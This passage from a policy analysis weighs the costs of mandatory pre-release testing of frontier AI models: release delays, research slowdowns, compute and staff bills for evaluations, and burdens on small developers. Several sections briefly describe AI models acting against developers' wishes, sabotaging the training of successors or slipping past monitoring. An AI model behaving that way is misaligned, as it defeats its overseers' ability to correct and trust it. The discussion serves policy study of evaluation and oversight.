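The median shortfall is 14 business days, so a law requiring 20 business days of outside testing would have delayed a typical release in the table by nearly three weeks if evaluators had started no earlier than they did. The delay would be smaller under a rule that also counted the developer's own testing, which the table leaves out. The sample may be unrepresentative, since many developers used outside evaluators without disclosing how long the evaluators had.

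Starting tests before release can reduce the delay. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and spent three weeks on its evaluation. A 20-day minimum that accepted work on checkpoints would have delayed the release by at most a week, and not at all if METR had kept testing until the launch.

Short testing periods limit what evaluators can find out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for a substantially new system, the same figure as in the EU code.

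### What two weeks might cost a developer

Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5%, each day without it costs about $9.2 million. An added delay of ten business days, or 14 calendar days, would therefore cost about $130 million, which is 0.8% of the quarter's revenue.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model raises revenue by 5%. The same two-week delay would cost the developer $26 million if the model raised revenue by 1%, and $260 million if it raised revenue by 10%. If the delay were 14 business days, the median shortfall in the table, the loss at 5% would rise from $130 million to about $180 million.

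Lost revenue probably overstates the developer's loss, because serving the extra customers would have cost money and some of them will buy the service two weeks later. But if a rival not subject to the rule launches a better model during those two weeks, customers may sign long contracts with that rival, and the loss could be larger than in the illustration.

### Why waits before research use add up

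A testing rule that applies only to public release makes customers wait, but the developer can use the model in the meantime. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and releases each one two weeks late. The tenth release is also two weeks late, because the developer started training each model on time. Late releases could still slow research a little by reducing the money available for computing.

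Delaying internal use also slows work on later models, because developers use each model to help build its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. If research stopped for two weeks after every model, the total delay would reach 12 weeks after six models. In practice researchers would carry on with the previous model and lose less time. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they would lose 10 days per model, or 60 days over six models.

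Two groups responded to Amodei's proposal of a 60-to-90-day wait by estimating its effect, both using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

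| Delay imposed | Milestone | Estimated effect on its arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before research use | Automated AI research | About 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automated white-collar work | About 4 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
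| 60-to-90-day wait | Automated AI research | About 2 months later | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automated white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months later | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |

Both waits delay superintelligence by more than twice their own length. Gould and Bostock still consider 126 days a short time, and explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Similarly, delaying one training run has little effect because other research continues meanwhile, although Lifland thinks the forecasting model somewhat underestimates that effect.

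These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. His figures are medians of wide ranges. A developer that could exempt minor updates might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

The forecasts also depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), partly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic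 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Changing one assumption can move the forecasts by more than any of the proposed waits. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures model and assumed that AI would improve more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value. The forecast date for automating white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. Estimates of a wait's effects are therefore most useful for comparing policies, and much less reliable as numbers of days.

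An elicitation minimum that applied before internal use would act like one of these waits, and opponents could fairly cite the estimates against it. The estimates are mostly irrelevant to a minimum that applies only before public release.

### Lost benefits to users and defenders

Even a short delay keeps a better model from people who could use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects enormous benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. If a new model led to a treatment that saved 1,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by two weeks would result in about 38 more deaths.

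That calculation holds only if delaying the model's release also delays the treatment. Laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing take up much of the time needed to develop a drug, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one. A delay causes a more immediate loss when the model does the whole job itself, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a hospital's software.

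Defenders' need for new models is therefore a stronger objection than the general loss of benefits. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay connected with the AI Futures Project, argues that public release lets a wider range of defenders guard against misuse. But it accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. It adds that a developer can make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much, whereas defenders of computer networks often need the same abilities as attackers.

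A delay that applies to everyone keeps the model from attackers as well as defenders. It hurts defenders if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, for example from a foreign developer, or already know about flaws that the new model would have helped defenders fix. Otherwise, a two-week delay mostly means that both sides start using the model two weeks later.

### Foreign rivals and the order of release

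The strength of the objection from foreign competition depends on whether the rule delays research use or only public release. If it delays only public release, a foreign developer gains two weeks in which to win customers, but the covered developer's technical lead barely changes because it can keep using its new model for research. Delaying research use reduces that lead, because the foreign developer can use its own newest model immediately.

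Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and cites this as a reason not to stop development, but he still wants to slow it down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the worry about China and agrees with it. The answer is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. This is a serious objection to relying on a long national slowdown, but it has much less force against two weeks of testing.

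A rule that delays every developer it covers by the same amount doesn't change the order in which they release. If one company would have launched on 1 March and its rival on 10 March, and the rule delays both by two weeks, the first company still launches nine days ahead, and neither gains customers from the other because of the rule.

A minimum can change the order of releases if one company was testing less than the other. Suppose Company A finishes its model on business day 10, tests for five days and releases on day 15. Company B finishes on day 0, tests for 20 days and releases on day 20. Under a 20-day minimum, Company B still releases on day 20, but Company A can't release until day 30. Company A loses the lead it gained by testing less. A common minimum would therefore help developers that want to test thoroughly but fear that customers will go to a faster rival.

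### Countries that might lose access

A government whose country doesn't build frontier models may also worry about losing access to them. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. According to Business Quarter, he argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so Britain acting alone could do little to restrain it and might lose access to the technology, including tools it needs to defend itself. The day before, Metreweli had called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

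Reynolds's argument is strongest where a country is a small market and requires tests that nobody else does. A developer would compare the cost of those tests with its sales there, and might launch late or not at all. But the likely loss depends on the rule. If Britain required 20 business days of testing and accepted tests the developer had already run for the European Union, the British rule might add no delay. If it required separate tests by British evaluators, British customers might wait weeks for the developer to get a testing slot while people in other countries used the model.

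Countries can reduce this risk by recognising one another's evaluations. The British government says it wants international agreement on technical standards and independent verification, and plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Such an agreement would address the problem of access better than separate national rules, but Britain remains without a testing requirement of its own while negotiations continue. Reynolds's warning also isn't decisive for larger markets, since developers would lose far more by leaving the European Union or the United States.

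### Does delaying release prolong secret internal use?

Some people who worry about AI's risks also object to delaying public release, arguing that a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse such a model, that it could act against its developer's wishes, and that thieves could steal its weights. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, instead of treating a model as safe until its release.

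*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back public release may do harm unless development and internal use slow down too. A model doing AI research inside a company shapes its successors, so if it has goals its developers didn't intend, or secretly serves a few people, it could pass those goals on before the public sees anything wrong. The essay also argues that delay keeps governments from seeing what the newest models can do, prevents outside safety researchers from studying them, and gives the developer's staff abilities that nobody else has. It names the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could delay public release, and suggests that such policies may do more harm than good, though its author is far from confident.

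Jacob Brinton's essay *If it's not safe for the public* reports that Anthropic began using a first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay also uses a chart from METR's assessment to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index.

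Patel expects the gap to grow. As progress speeds up, the same number of weeks represents a larger difference in ability. Preparing a model for the public takes effort that a company could spend on research, and releasing a model that replaces workers may provoke the public or the government. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investment fund letter on Anthropic. The letter estimated that the company's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. If those figures are right, public sales are becoming a weaker reason to release the newest model.

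Two extra weeks of required testing would have lengthened a four-month gap by about 12%. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, and in the essay's other recent examples the US government restricted particular models, so no testing minimum caused these delays. The argument is therefore much stronger against withholding a model indefinitely than against a fixed testing period of a few weeks. But if AI progress is twice as fast as it used to be, those weeks contain twice as much progress. A queue for evaluators could also turn the weeks into months.

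### Patel's public waiting period

To deal with the gap, Patel would change Amodei's waiting period so that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Developers could still take time before release to add safeguards, and they could block the public version from doing frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. A company that wanted to use its new model for research would have a strong reason to release it.

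Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous for building more powerful AI. He argues that if a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone build a weapon, the company shouldn't trust that monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its successor. Some employees apparently think their companies already have models this dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was growing dangerously fast.

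This works well for the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes, but less well for misuse. A company can choose which employees use a model and watch them closely, while a public model will reach some people who want to hurt others. A model could therefore be acceptable for supervised research but too dangerous to release publicly. AdamYedidia, who largely supports the proposal, also questions whether 90 days without trouble in public would show that a model is safe for research. Ordinary users give a model few chances to tamper with the training of its successor.

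Patel's rule would also make developers more tempted to rush testing before release, because each day of testing would delay the model's use in research. An elicitation minimum would limit that temptation. If 20 business days of testing were followed by 90 days of public use, research use would begin about 118 calendar days after the final version was ready. Testing during training could bring the delay closer to 90 days.

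Another way to close the gap between internal and public access is to require testing before internal use too. annawang proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, since blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. If the company's researchers and the public get the model on the same day, testing delays both without widening the gap between them.

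People who support slowing AI disagree about whether such waits are the best method. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), rates a cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research as about equal to such waits or slightly better. It would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a wait come later. Anthropic has begun more modestly, by committing not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Olle Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment is still relevant to an elicitation minimum, because evaluators could use those 14 days to test the model without delaying research further.

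### Staged release and emergency exceptions

A testing minimum could reduce the harm from delay by letting vetted defenders use a model while evaluators finish their work. Anthropic gave this kind of early access to a preview version of Mythos. Besides its launch partners, it included more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

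The law would then have to define what counts as a release. Anthropic's safety policy attached a duty to "public deployment". *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* criticises the company, arguing that it could only have met this duty by counting public deployment from the day the 40 organisations got access, even though partners had already been using the model for weeks. A testing law could avoid this problem by setting separate conditions for each stage, such as a short set of tests before vetted organisations get access and the full minimum before everyone else does.

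Staged release doesn't provide all the benefits of a public one. *Beware delaying public deployment* estimates that limited release misses most of them, because society learns less about what the model can do. Small organisations may also need protection but lack the contacts to get onto a developer's list. These are reasons to keep the limited stage short and give it an end date.

Some in industry would prefer outside assessment to happen after release. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a lobbying paper on the EU code, objected to guaranteeing outside evaluators enough time, computing power and access. It asked the drafters to recognise assessment after release instead, through independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. This would remove the delay from outside testing, and a developer can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its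 own servers. But by then someone may have used a dangerous ability, and nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded. When a model's abilities are new, assessment after release should therefore add to earlier testing rather than replace it.

An emergency exception would cover cases where waiting is dangerous. Suppose a harmful model is attacking hospital networks and a developer has just trained another that can stop it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint to respond to that incident, and a public body would have to confirm or revoke that decision soon afterwards. The same exception could apply to external use. Limiting it to one checkpoint and one incident would stop a developer from using an emergency to release the model to all its customers.

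## What does thorough elicitation cost in staff and compute?

A developer that tests a model more thoroughly pays for extra staff, compute, outside evaluators, and paperwork documenting the tests for regulators. These costs are separate from the revenue it loses if the release is late. Compute was a small part of the total when people first tried to estimate it in 2023, but its share has grown because a model can now use millions of tokens on a single task.

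### An estimate from 2023

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an itemised estimate of what one proposed law would have cost developers. The organisation, which favoured strict rules for general-purpose models, published it while EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act. It priced Article 28b of the European Parliament's version from June 2023, which it considered the heaviest set of duties on the table. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it expected these extra costs:

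- Staff, €362,500: five people for three months on San Francisco salaries. Two were professional red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) at about €425,000 a year, and three were operations and legal officers at €200,000.
- Outside evaluation, €101,162: ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fixed fees, and a month of support from the developer's own staff. The figure includes a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation.
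- Documentation and quality management, €360,000: a figure based mainly on the European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

These items add up to about €824,000, or 1.34% of the total investment in the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, The Future Society assumed more than five months of extra internal testing, a three-month outside evaluation and a 90% chance of needing a second one. The cost rose to about €1.4 million, but the investment rose from €61 million to €2 billion, so the share fell to 0.07%.

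Little of this €824,000 would have paid for elicitation. The two red-teamers account for about €212,000, while documentation and quality management cost €360,000. A developer could therefore have spent the whole sum and still tested its model lightly.

The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. For GPT-4, it put the compliance cost at 0.22% of a €457 million investment. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were assigned to GPT-4, the share would be about 0.7%, which is still small but three times the published figure.

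The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the final AI Act replaced Article 28b and the Code of Practice added detailed duties on elicitation and outside evaluation that The Future Society could not have priced. The estimate also omits evaluation compute, which was reasonable when most tests consisted of questions with short answers. Asking 200 questions ten times each, at 2,000 tokens per answer, uses 4 million tokens, which would cost $20 at $5 per million. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, can use more tokens than that on one attempt at one task.

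### The price of compute

A simple formula gives the compute cost of a set of tests:

compute cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose evaluators give a model 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 10 million tokens per attempt. They use 20 billion tokens, which cost $100,000 at $5 per million. If they allow 100 million tokens per attempt, the cost rises to $1 million.

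Whether $5 is a realistic price depends on the mix of tokens the model uses. Developers charge most for output (text the model writes), less for new input (text it reads for the first time), and least for cached input (text it has already processed). An agent rereads its own history at every step, so most of its tokens are usually cached input. The last column below assumes 95% cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, and leaves out any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

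| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Average for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.37 |

The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and an OpenAI price list that includes the cheaper Sol. By this calculation, $5 is a cautious assumption for agents. It would be about right for Fable 5.2 if 12% of the tokens were output, which might happen on a problem that requires long reasoning and little tool use.

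Actual bills support the lower figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which is $0.85 per million tokens. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $0.85 per million tokens, the example above would cost much less:

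| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost at $5 per million | Cost at $0.85 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20 billion | $100,000 | $17,000 |
| 50 million | 100 billion | $500,000 | $85,000 |
| 100 million | 200 billion | $1,000,000 | $170,000 |

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, calculated a much higher cost of $12,500 for each of AISI's 100-million-token attempts with Claude Mythos Preview. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this is a ceiling, because it prices every token at the model's output rate of $125 per million. If every token were priced at the input rate of $25 per million, an attempt would cost $2,500, and caching would probably reduce that further.

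The formula can also overstate the cost because an attempt may use fewer tokens than the limit allows. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Its partner Irregular, a security company, let models take up to 1,000 turns and paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A single attempt is therefore affordable, and the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

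A developer running its own model doesn't pay list prices, so its cash cost is probably even lower. But testing uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments, and when chips are scarce, losing that use may matter more to the developer than the cost of electricity.

### When more compute is worth buying

AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same amount. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 50 to 100 million. In the example, at $5 per million tokens, the first increase costs an extra $100,000 and the second an extra $500,000. An evaluator can keep raising the limit to gain a little more certainty, but each doubling costs twice as much as the last.

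Even so, the later steps can be worth taking. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. At the same rate, the higher limit would reveal 16 more tasks that the model could do among the 200 in the example. The extra compute would cost $400,000 at $5 per million tokens, or $25,000 for each of those 16 tasks. At $0.85 per million, it would cost about $4,250 per task. Either amount is small if one of those tasks is a step in an attack on a power grid and the developer had thought its model couldn't do it.

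On some other tests, extra compute barely raises scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers compared typical token budgets with larger ones, giving models five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. Raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, by only 0.3 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 10 million improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 points, but the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

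The formula shows that the return on extra spending differed between the two benchmarks. For one model under one set of conditions, the extra tokens would cost up to $35,000 on SWE-Bench Pro at $5 per million, compared with $2,700 on FrontierMath. A rule that set the same token budget for every test would make developers pay for the extra tokens on both, whatever the return. A pilot on a few tasks would often show which tests warrant the larger budget.

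### Published costs of whole evaluations

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article from April 2026, collects the costs of many public benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. That is less than $2 per run, or about $4,400 for each of its nine models. Running everything eight times to get reliable scores would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

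Some tests need hardware and grading as well as tokens. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 for one evaluation. About $8,000 of this pays for the agent's tokens, and $1,320 pays for a second model that grades the work. The agent also needs a graphics processor for 12 hours per paper. One evaluation on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500, of which about $2,700 is for processors and would be missed by a formula that counts only tokens.

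Higher spending does not guarantee better elicitation. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A law that measured effort in dollars would count the first test as more thorough, even though it showed slightly less ability.

These benchmarks measure general abilities, so their prices are only a guide to the cost of testing for biological or cyber risks. But they are far below the cost of training a typical frontier language model, which is $50 million to $100 million according to the article. Even one expensive benchmark can exceed the budget of a university group or a small institute, so a law that relies on independent evaluators should make the developer supply the compute or pay for it.

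### Experts and human trials

Compute figures leave out the cost of the people who design tests, repair broken tools and review what the model did. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day each, five outside experts would cost roughly $300,000 for 20 business days, the Code's example of enough time. At AISI's price of $85 per attempt, the same money would buy about 3,500 attempts of 100 million tokens each. Running more attempts with fewer staff is of little use if nobody notices that a broken tool caused the failures.

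Human trials cost more per result because evaluators must recruit people and give them time to work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. A benchmark that tests the model alone can't measure this difference directly, since the result also depends on how well people use the model.

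Laboratory trials add the cost of equipment, materials and supervision. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which novices carried out laboratory work with or without AI models from mid-2025. The AI group had greater success at 16 of 17 steps, but the results were not statistically significant. A larger trial might settle the question, but it would be expensive because halving the margin of error takes about four times as many participants. A trial that paid 150 people $40 an hour for 40 hours each would spend $240,000 on pay. With four times as many people, that would rise to $960,000, before laboratory costs.

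However, staff may be a bigger constraint than money. A post published by METR (2026) on lessons from a randomised trial of AI in biology identifies a shortage of talent, especially people who can run operations, as the main barrier to more trials. The post also warns that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and recommends a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether cheaper benchmarks predict what people can do.

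An elicitation minimum that required a laboratory trial for every release would therefore be hard to meet at any price. Several developers could more practically share the cost of regular trials and use the results to choose benchmarks for each release. They would also avoid competing for the few people who can run such trials. But a new model might help novices in ways that the last trial could not reveal, so a large jump in ability might still justify a separate trial.

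### Official and industry estimates

Governments have published little about what the new laws will cost developers. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature covers costs to the state, such as running a public computing cluster and enforcing whistleblower protections. Official estimates of developers' costs under Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's Code are hard to find. The available American estimates count hours of compliance work and include no separate figure for elicitation.

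The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank critical of New York's RAISE Act, asked leading language models to read the act and estimate the work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At $100 an hour, that would cost $107,000 to $281,000. The estimates were for the 2025 version of the act, which required detailed testing records. The final law, which takes effect in January, dropped that requirement, so the estimates may not apply to it.

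The method is also unreliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, applied it to a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The three language models he used gave first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. The department had estimated 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each.

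Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, called the official figure much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Official estimates deserve some suspicion, because a government audit cited by Rinehart found large errors in both directions. But the objections also concerned a reporting rule, and a developer can fill in a quarterly report without running any extra tests.

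In the absence of a better estimate, the figures above can at least give a sense of scale. The following bill is for one release by a hypothetical developer that tests generously:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff | Five testers for three months, at $450,000 a year each | $562,500 |
| Compute | 200 tasks, ten attempts each, 100 million tokens per attempt, $5 per million | $1,000,000 |
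| Outside evaluators | Five experts for 20 business days, at $3,000 a day each | $300,000 |
| Paperwork | 2,810 hours at $100 an hour | $281,000 |
| Total | | About $2.1 million |

The total could easily be double this if the developer tests several checkpoints or runs a human trial. It could also fall to about $1.3 million if the developer paid the same price for compute as AISI, because the compute would then cost only $170,000. Even the doubled total would be minor for a company the size of the one in the earlier example, which lost about $130 million in revenue from a two-week delay, but it would be a bigger burden for a smaller company.

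Such a developer would gladly pay more to finish sooner. It can run thousands of attempts at once if it has enough chips, and it can hire more people to read the results, although new staff need time to learn the work. Spending more would shorten the required period if the minimum specified the testing to be done, but not if it specified only a number of days. A minimum set only in days might therefore cost the developer more even though its testing found less.

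### Stopping early

Evaluators can also save compute by ending a test once more attempts would add little information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that does this. Evaluators normally choose the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every task. With optstop, they set the precision they need, and the software ends the test when the result is that precise.

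After each batch of attempts, the software calculates a credible interval for each task and each group of tasks. This interval is the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. The software stops making attempts when the interval is narrow enough or when further attempts no longer narrow it. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested the tool in nine settings, nearly all with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran every planned attempt and recorded where the tool would have stopped, to compare the shortened result with the full one. The tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. Stopping early would have changed scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and by 2.2 points at most.

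For tests that a model either passes or fails, the average saving was 73%. The same saving would cut the cost of the example above from $100,000 to about $27,000. Or the evaluators could spend the original $100,000 on fewer but longer attempts, of about 37 million tokens each. That would often be the better choice when testing for dangerous capabilities, because the software reduces the number of attempts but doesn't show what a model could do with more time.

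Those savings may not carry over to dangerous capability evaluations. Pilditch used ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, with no long agent tasks, and notes that the savings are smaller for tests with fewer tasks or attempts. The article on evaluation costs reports that other methods of shrinking benchmarks cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 for simple question sets, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agents. The method it describes for agents keeps tasks of medium difficulty. That would be a poor choice here because the hardest tasks may be the dangerous ones.

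The software has a safeguard for rare successes. If a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, it stops only when the interval is five times narrower than usual. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch checked the safeguard separately. It can miss a danger hidden by the average. A model that always solves 4 of 200 tasks and never solves the rest averages 2%, which is above the threshold, but those four tasks may be the ones that matter.

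The software may even stop before it has tried every task. In the setting with the largest saving, it would have stopped after 54 attempts, leaving at least 146 of the 200 tasks untried. Skipping tasks hardly matters for an average score on a writing test, but in a set of cyberattack tasks, a skipped task might be the only one the model could complete. The software's intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

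A rule that set a minimum number of tokens for testing could forbid early stopping. If a law required 20 billion tokens, a developer that stopped after 5.4 billion would break it, even if the rest would not have changed the result. The developer would probably run the unnecessary attempts to be sure of complying. None of the laws and bills described earlier sets such a minimum. The Code calls for "adequate" compute budgets, so a developer may stop early if it can justify the decision.

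A numerical minimum could allow early stopping by setting the token limit for each attempt instead of the total used. For example, it could require evaluators to allow at least 50 million tokens per attempt, try every task at least three times, and choose their stopping rule before they begin. In the 200-task example, three attempts at each task would take 600 of the 2,000 planned attempts, so the developer could still skip up to 70% of them. An inspector could check the result without repeating the test, because optstop records every decision to stop and the reason.

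## Do the requirements favour large developers?

Testing rules can favour large developers, but the American laws mostly avoid this by applying their main duties only to companies with substantial revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes from training compute alone that a model is covered, so it is more likely to burden small developers.

The argument that minimum testing requirements protect large developers starts with the fixed cost of testing, which takes a larger share of a small budget. Qualified evaluators are scarce and will work for whoever pays most. Large developers also help write the standard, which may end up requiring what they already do. Smaller rivals then fall behind or never start, and customers have fewer models to choose from.

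### Testing costs and delay costs

The table below applies the generous estimate of testing costs, about $2.1 million per release, to four hypothetical developers. It also includes the cost of a two-week delay, assuming, as in the earlier $130 million illustration, that a new model raises revenue by 5%.

| Annual revenue | Testing | Two-week delay | Total | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
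| $50 million | $2.1 million | $0.1 million | $2.2 million | 4.4% |
| $500 million | $2.1 million | $1.0 million | $3.1 million | 0.6% |
| $5 billion | $2.1 million | $9.6 million | $11.7 million | 0.23% |
| $68 billion | $2.1 million | $130 million | $132 million | 0.19% |

The largest developer loses 60 times as many dollars as the smallest, but the smallest loses a share of its revenue more than 20 times as large. Above about $1.1 billion in revenue, the delay costs more than the testing, so large developers have good reason to dislike a waiting period, which weakens the idea that they would want one to hurt their rivals. But the delay costs every developer in this example the same 0.19% of revenue, so it never reverses the small developer's disadvantage.

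A start-up may also lose more from delay than the table shows. If it has no product on sale and spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, a two-week delay costs it about $4.6 million, more than twice the testing bill.

Revenue is a poor yardstick for a company that relies on investors' money, so it helps to compare testing costs with training costs as well. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047, training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations then cost over $100 million. Testing would add about 2% to a $100 million training run. At the same prices, a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $10 million, and testing would add 21%. The Future Society's estimates also fall as models get larger, from 1.34% of investment for a smaller model to 0.07% for a larger one.

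Part of the cost is lower for a small developer, because small models are cheaper to run. The $2.1 million includes $1 million for 2,000 long attempts. Those attempts would cost about $2,400 at the $1.19 per attempt that AISI estimated for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the other $1.1 million pays for staff, outside experts and paperwork, and a cheaper model doesn't reduce those costs much.

### Who gets the evaluators?

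If evaluators sell their time to the highest bidder, small developers will wait longest. On the assumptions above, a developer with $68 billion in revenue loses about $9 million for each day its model is late, while one with $500 million loses about $68,000. The large developer would therefore pay over 100 times as much to have its model evaluated one day sooner.

Large developers can also hire away the evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators who work beside the company's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. He is concerned about independence, but departures would also leave fewer evaluators for everyone else.

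King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more optimistic about the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would create licensed verifiers. He expects verifiers to compete on price, speed and competence, since no developer wants a slow one. Competition should bring more people into the field over time, though it won't help much in the first year or two. The bill also limits the problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers, while others need a compliance audit, which takes less skill.

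### Who shapes the standard?

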